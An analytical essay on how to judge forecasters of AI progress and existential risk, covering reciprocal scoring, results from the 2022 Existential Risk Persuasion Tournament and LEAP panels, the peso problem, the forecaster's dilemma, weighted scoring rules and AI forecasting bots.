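Reciprocal scoring may not rank forecasters by accuracy when the question is how fast AI will progress. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI progress that later occurred on four benchmarks, and experts gave it 24.6 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Although these questions had real outcomes, the table shows how reciprocal scoring would have treated three forecasts of such an event if the target had been the superforecasters' 9.7 percent.

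| Forecast | Squared distance from the superforecasters | Brier score once the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 0 | 0.82 |
| 24.6% | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The scores would have ranked the forecasters in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. The forecaster who shared the superforecasters' mistake would have got a perfect score, and the one closest to the truth would have got the worst. She would also have had a reason to hide what she believed, so the organisers would have lost information that could have corrected the median.

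In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call scores based on other people's forecasts a "silver standard", and would trust them only if they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real outcomes. They also recommend asking people both for their own forecast of a distant event and for a prediction of the other team's median. Someone who believes 50 percent can then say so and still earn money by predicting that the other team's median will be 10 percent. This protects dissenters, but it pays them only for predicting the median, so their own forecast again depends on their honesty and conscientiousness.

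Organisers can also score people against a later forecast instead of their contemporaries' forecasts, which gives them a reason to correct an error they expect others to eventually notice. For example, Metaculus's estimate for its harder AGI list moved from June 2033 to April 2030 in about a year. Someone who had already forecast 2030 would have been three years off when scored against her contemporaries, but almost exactly right when scored against the later estimate. The later estimate could also be wrong, so matching it doesn't prove that 2030 is right.

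Another option is to have people predict the views of groups that disagree. Karger and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and others that identifies four schools of thought about China and suggests that the best forecasters will be those who can predict what each school would say. For AI, a sceptic would earn money by predicting the median forecast of people worried about AI, and a worried participant would earn money by predicting the sceptics' median. This rewards people for understanding an opposing view without making them adopt it, but the organisers still have several forecasts and no score for judging which is best.

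### Are people who can predict others also right about AI?

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring on a large scale. For outcomes after 2030, 169 superforecasters and experts gave their own forecasts and predicted those of both groups. They could earn bonuses for predicting the groups' forecasts accurately. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who did this better gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, and the difference was especially large among the AI experts. In the table, a catastrophe means AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

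| Median forecast of risk from AI | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts at predicting others | All superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |

A fifth of about 30 AI experts is only six people, so the middle column is very uncertain. But the pattern was similar among superforecasters, whose median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent overall and about 0.09 percent in the top fifth.

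Being able to predict others may be a sign of good judgement, in which case the lower estimates deserve more weight. Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test* reports that, on ordinary questions, scores for predicting others identify good forecasters almost as well as their actual results do, which gives this view some support. But the crowd's forecast is usually fairly accurate on questions that resolve soon, so a person who can predict the crowd can also predict the outcome. That may not hold for extinction in 2100, because nobody knows whether the crowd is accurate about it.

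The pattern could also arise without any difference in judgement. If people partly assume that others think as they do, those already near the group's median will predict that median best, whether or not it is right. Most participants gave low probabilities of extinction, so this would favour people with low estimates. It would favour people with high estimates if most participants had given high probabilities.

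The results only partly fit this explanation, which implies that each group should be better than the other at predicting its own members. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters, but the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Perhaps superforecasters understand other people's views better. They may also have had an advantage in predicting their own group because it is a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years.

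In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how much long-term risk others saw. The believers' own long-term forecasts were especially extreme, but their short-term ones weren't. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

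Overestimating agreement can be rational. In the truth serum example, a persuaded expert who reasons perfectly expects half of her colleagues to agree, but only a fifth of them do if the case is weak. The same mistake is harder to defend in people who had spent four months discussing the question with the forecasters they were trying to predict. They should have had a good idea of what the others thought, even if they still believed the others were wrong.

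In a reply to the institute's announcement, one reader pointed to forecasters who had done unusually well in other competitions, including the group Samotsvety, the combined forecast on Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford. All of them put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The reader conceded that the sample was very small and that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities, which might explain why they agree. But these forecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolved, while the tournament's top scorers on distant risks had shown only that they could predict the other participants' answers.

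## Does a good record on short-term questions show whose view of a transformed world to trust?

A forecaster's good record on resolved questions is a reason to trust their view of AI only if their skill carries over from events a few months away to changes nobody has seen before. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament partly to find out whether it does.

### The 2022 tournament, three years on

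The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of discussion and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They stopped forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

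By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
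| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts' figures make each of the four results between 2 and 4 times as likely as the superforecasters' figures do, which is modest evidence in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. They share a cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are closer to one event than to four.

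On the climate questions, though, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected more progress in their own technology than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

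Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the participants had skill, but their overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer one group's view of AI.

Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, also did well. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation better than the individuals, but it showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule and none of beating the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A rule that predicts no change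 will miss every turning point, so if it scores as well as a superforecaster, the questions can't distinguish people who would see a turning point coming from people who assume there won't be one.

The institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's other measure of skill, reciprocal scoring, did show a link, as the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe.

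A modest link could still have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from zero, and luck on 38 questions lowers the measured correlation. If lasting skill explained only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as 0.15.

### How more recent forecasts have done

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, so perhaps they couldn't have known better. That doesn't excuse LEAP's panel, which made its forecasts after the release. Here are three of the panel's forecasts, with what has happened so far.

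| Question | Asked | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, reached after the survey closed |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helps to | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Two solved by November 2026 |

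The first miss looks the worst, because a score the experts expected in 2030 arrived almost at once, but the test has only 15 problems. According to a note under Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the new model solved five of them, and earlier models had together solved three. The forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems.

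On the second question, the superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours. The public's was 3 hours, which METR's May figure had already passed. To get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, AI's time horizon would have to double about every seven months. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. Together, those medians imply that progress would slow after 2026 to roughly one doubling every three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, a milder slowdown. The experts may still be right about the later years, but by early May AI had already made most of the progress they expected for the rest of 2026.

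People had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2025. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI had set the system to work on all six open problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying "we didn't expect it to solve any".

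On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and around 2035 a week before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't keep their forecasts current, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

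An event with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so a single Yes does not refute the LEAP median. The spread of opinion is more informative. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a quarter of the experts gave AI at least a 50 percent chance of such a result by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10 percent or less. The proofs favour the first group over the second by at least 5 to 1.

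Even this comparison depends on what the experts thought they were forecasting. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the question resolves Yes only on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. If the AI only assisted, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the proof would probably have been impossible without it. Many experts with low forecasts pointed to the institute's rule that at least two years must pass between publication and a prize. The question doesn't require a prize, but an expert who forecast 10 percent could have thought that a proof by 2027 had a 20 percent chance and that the institute had an even chance of reporting it in time. Her record on the mathematics would then be better than her score suggests.

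Others had doubted that AI could do the mathematics. They wrote that the problems need deep new concepts, which current AI couldn't supply, or that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. The second argument failed because it relied on a past rate, and the process that produced that rate had changed.

The survey that Epoch AI describes showed, for SWE-bench, that forecasters don't always expect too little of AI. They can also overreact. After the Riemann proof, the market price of a bet that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but calls the rise an overreaction. He also thinks traders were too confident in giving a 16 percent chance of a verified answer within 37 days.

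LEAP's panel had already raised its expectations before either proof. In spring 2026 the panel again forecast AI's place on the Technological Richter Scale in 2040, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15 percent moved up by more than one level and 11 percent moved down by more than one. Nobody will be able to say which of them were right to move, because Murphy and colleagues decided the question was too subjective to resolve.

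All of these questions are about what AI can do or how important it will seem, so a good record on them is much less informative about who can forecast the economy. The economists in Karger's survey disagreed mostly about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI, and hardly at all about which level would come. An economist could have forecast every benchmark and both proofs correctly without showing any ability to predict whether 30 percent growth follows.

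### What five quiet years are worth

Two forecasters might agree about everything except the chance of a regime change, such as the start of explosive growth, which one puts at 2 percent a year and the other at 10 percent. The first forecaster's probability of five years without the change is 0.98⁵, or 90 percent, and the second's is 0.90⁵, or 59 percent. Five such years would therefore be weak evidence, favouring the first forecaster by only about 1.5 to 1. If the change then comes, that single year favours the second by 5 to 1.

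| Quiet years so far | Evidence for the 2% forecaster | Overall evidence if the change comes the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 for the 10% forecaster |
| 5 | 1.5 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 for the 10% forecaster |
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 for the 10% forecaster |
| 19 | 5 to 1 | About even |
| 30 | 13 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 for the 2% forecaster |

It takes 19 quiet years to provide as much evidence as one year in which the change happens. In each quiet year, the first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the second gets 0.01. If they also answer 100 ordinary questions equally well, their averages after five quiet years would differ by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a leaderboard.

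In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

A forecasting record from a period without major change mostly measures how well people forecast such periods, so it is weak evidence of how well they would forecast a regime change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, a 2023 essay, raises the related objection that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions about AI. The tournament's accuracy results, which came later, give that objection some support.

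### The peso problem

Economists call it a "peso problem" when forecasts look biased only because the event behind them hasn't happened yet. Mexico held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar from 1954 to 1976. In the early 1970s, peso deposits nevertheless paid more interest than dollar deposits, as if investors expected a devaluation. No devaluation came for years, so anyone who studied that period would have concluded that investors kept making the same mistake. In August 1976 the government let the peso float, and it soon lost more than a third of its value against the dollar.

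The same thing could happen with AI and growth. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each year has a 5 percent chance of 30 percent growth and otherwise expects 2.5 percent. Her mean forecast is 3.9 percent, which is 1.4 percentage points too high in every ordinary year. Even if she is exactly right about the risk, there is a 60 percent chance that ten years pass without a boom. An analyst looking back on those years would see ten errors in the same direction and might well mistakenly lower her next forecast to 2.5 percent.

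But anyone who predicts something that doesn't happen can use this defence. People remember the peso because the devaluation came, and there must be many feared devaluations that never did. Quiet years are weak evidence against a prediction, and the table shows how much they count. After 30 of them, a forecaster who still gives a 10 percent chance per year needs a better argument than the comparison with the peso.

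It also helps to ask forecasters for the probability of a break separately from their forecast for an ordinary year. The forecaster above would report a 5 percent chance of a break and an ordinary-year forecast of 2.5 percent, instead of an average of 3.9 percent. The forecaster can then build a record on the ordinary-year forecast every year, and nobody will mistake the chance of a break for a bias in that forecast.

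### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

After a crisis, people tend to seek out those who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) recalls how much attention went to the economists who had foreseen the financial crisis of 2007–08. Experts who fail to warn of a disaster can be punished harshly. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

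If people check forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is to predict disaster all the time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They illustrate it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and unpredictable noise. The perfect forecaster reports the knowable part. A second forecaster always reports the long-run average, zero. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

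| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but looks like the best if you examine only the extreme outcomes. The perfect forecaster does worse on those because they are usually partly due to noise, which she can't foresee.

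Probability forecasts have the same problem. Suppose that each year one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of a crisis and an alarmist gives 80 percent, and that one crisis occurs in ten years. In the crisis year, the alarmist has a Brier score of 0.04 (lower is better) and the other forecaster has 0.81. Over all ten years, the alarmist averages 0.58 and the other forecaster 0.09.

Giving crisis years more weight, instead of counting only those years, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a score counts ten times as much when the crisis happens, the incentive is the same as when a dollar is worth ten times as much after a Yes. A forecaster who believes the crisis has a 10 percent chance then gets her best expected score by reporting 53 percent. If only crisis years count, her best report is 100 percent. Paying for forecasts of extinction creates the opposite incentive, because forecasters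 can be paid only if the answer is No, so their best report is zero.

Weighted proper scoring rules avoid this by giving extra weight to part of the forecast instead of to the years in which something extreme happened. For growth, the organisers could ask for the probabilities that it exceeds 10, 20 and 30 percent, and add up the three Brier scores. They would calculate this total every year, whether or not there was a boom, and would ignore whether the forecaster expected 2 or 3 percent in an ordinary year.

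| Forecaster | Chance of growth above 10%, 20% and 30% | Score in a year of 3% growth | Score in a year of 25% growth | Average if one year in ten is a boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10%, 6%, 4% | 0.02 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Alarmist | 80%, 70%, 60% | 1.49 | 0.49 | 1.39 |

The alarmist still wins the boom year, but now pays for nine false alarms.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these rules are. Lerch and colleagues found theoretical reasons to think that the unweighted logarithmic score is better at detecting which of two forecasts is closer to the truth. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weighting helps when a forecast is good in the region that matters and poor elsewhere. Someone who understands what AI might do to an economy but not the business cycle could well produce such forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme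 events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends weighting to single-number forecasts, for which Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious solution. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) applies it to checks of calibration, meaning whether events given a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time.

None of this makes up for the lack of evidence. Until growth exceeds 10 percent, a weighted score for forecasts of such growth can only penalise false alarms, so it favours whoever gave the lowest probabilities.

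The dilemma also applies to how people talk about AI. Anyone who looks back at the olympiad gold medal and the Riemann proof and asks who predicted them is choosing questions by their answers. Someone who gave every proposed breakthrough a 95 percent chance would do very well on such a list. The 2022 tournament partly guards against this, because the institute wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, and the climate results show how the same optimism would have lowered a forecaster's score on other topics. But a reader who remembers only the four AI results loses that protection.

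Luck can also make a forecaster look skilled. If 1,000 people each pick a year at random for a crash that comes at some point in the next 20 years, about 50 will pick the right one. Those 50 will get media attention, and few people will hear of the other 950.

### Nobody scores a correct forecast of extinction

On human extinction, a track record can only favour the forecaster who gives the lower probability. Suppose the risk over the next decade really is 10 percent, and one forecaster says 10 percent while another says zero. If humanity goes extinct, no one will score the forecasts. If it survives, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0, where lower is better, so the forecaster who said zero has the better record even though she was wrong about the risk.

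People disagree about how much survival should count as evidence. Someone who wrote down both forecasts at the start of the decade could reason that one forecaster considered survival certain and the other considered it 90 percent likely, so surviving favours the first by about 1.1 to 1. A sceptic would answer that survivors could never have observed anything else, so their survival isn't evidence for either forecast. On either view, waiting longer can't produce evidence for the forecast that gave the higher risk.

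Forecasts of disasters smaller than extinction can be scored, because people would survive to score them. If an AI system killed a million people, forecasters who had given that a high probability would gain credit. Whether their forecasts of extinction also deserve trust depends on whether extinction and smaller disasters have similar causes, and people who disagree about the risk from AI often disagree about that.

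### Do AI forecasters have the same limits?

AI systems can now answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, so they can build track records much faster than people can. Those records are very good on ordinary questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. The professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals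 still beat every individual bot.

The ForecastBench result needs more caution than the Metaculus one. The superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares current AI systems with old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

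Some of the benchmark's questions also come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the market price. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. A system can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the market price. But when everybody makes the same mistake, as with the Riemann hypothesis, such a system will make it too.

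The questions are also short-term, and all those in the spring tournament resolved by May. Metaculus asked, for example, how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". The success of the no-change rule in 2022 suggests that this is excellent advice for such questions, but on a question about a regime change, it assumes from the start that the change is unlikely.

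AI models have made the same errors as people when forecasting AI progress, although some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a special problem. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus forecast of 2035, spread evenly over the years, implies about 0.8 percent for 40 days, so Claude's estimate was well below even that of a crowd whose forecast turned out to be much too late. Mowshowitz thought Claude's biggest mistake, which Claude itself later identified, was not considering that somebody might be asking because a proof already existed.

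AI forecasters may still overcome these limits. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he doubted in 2025 that language models could forecast as well as the best people, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights. Their solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind. (He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.) This is a fair point about reasoning ability, but a computer can check a proof at once and developers can use the result to train the next model, whereas nobody can check a forecast of a transformed economy until the transformation has happened.

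Games could provide some of the missing evidence. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they see a range of outcomes instead of the single one that history provides. They are using the game to study conditional and causal forecasts, but they could also change the rules halfway through some games without warning. Comparing each forecaster's accuracy before and after the change could show whether those who do best under stable rules are also the first to notice that the rules have changed.
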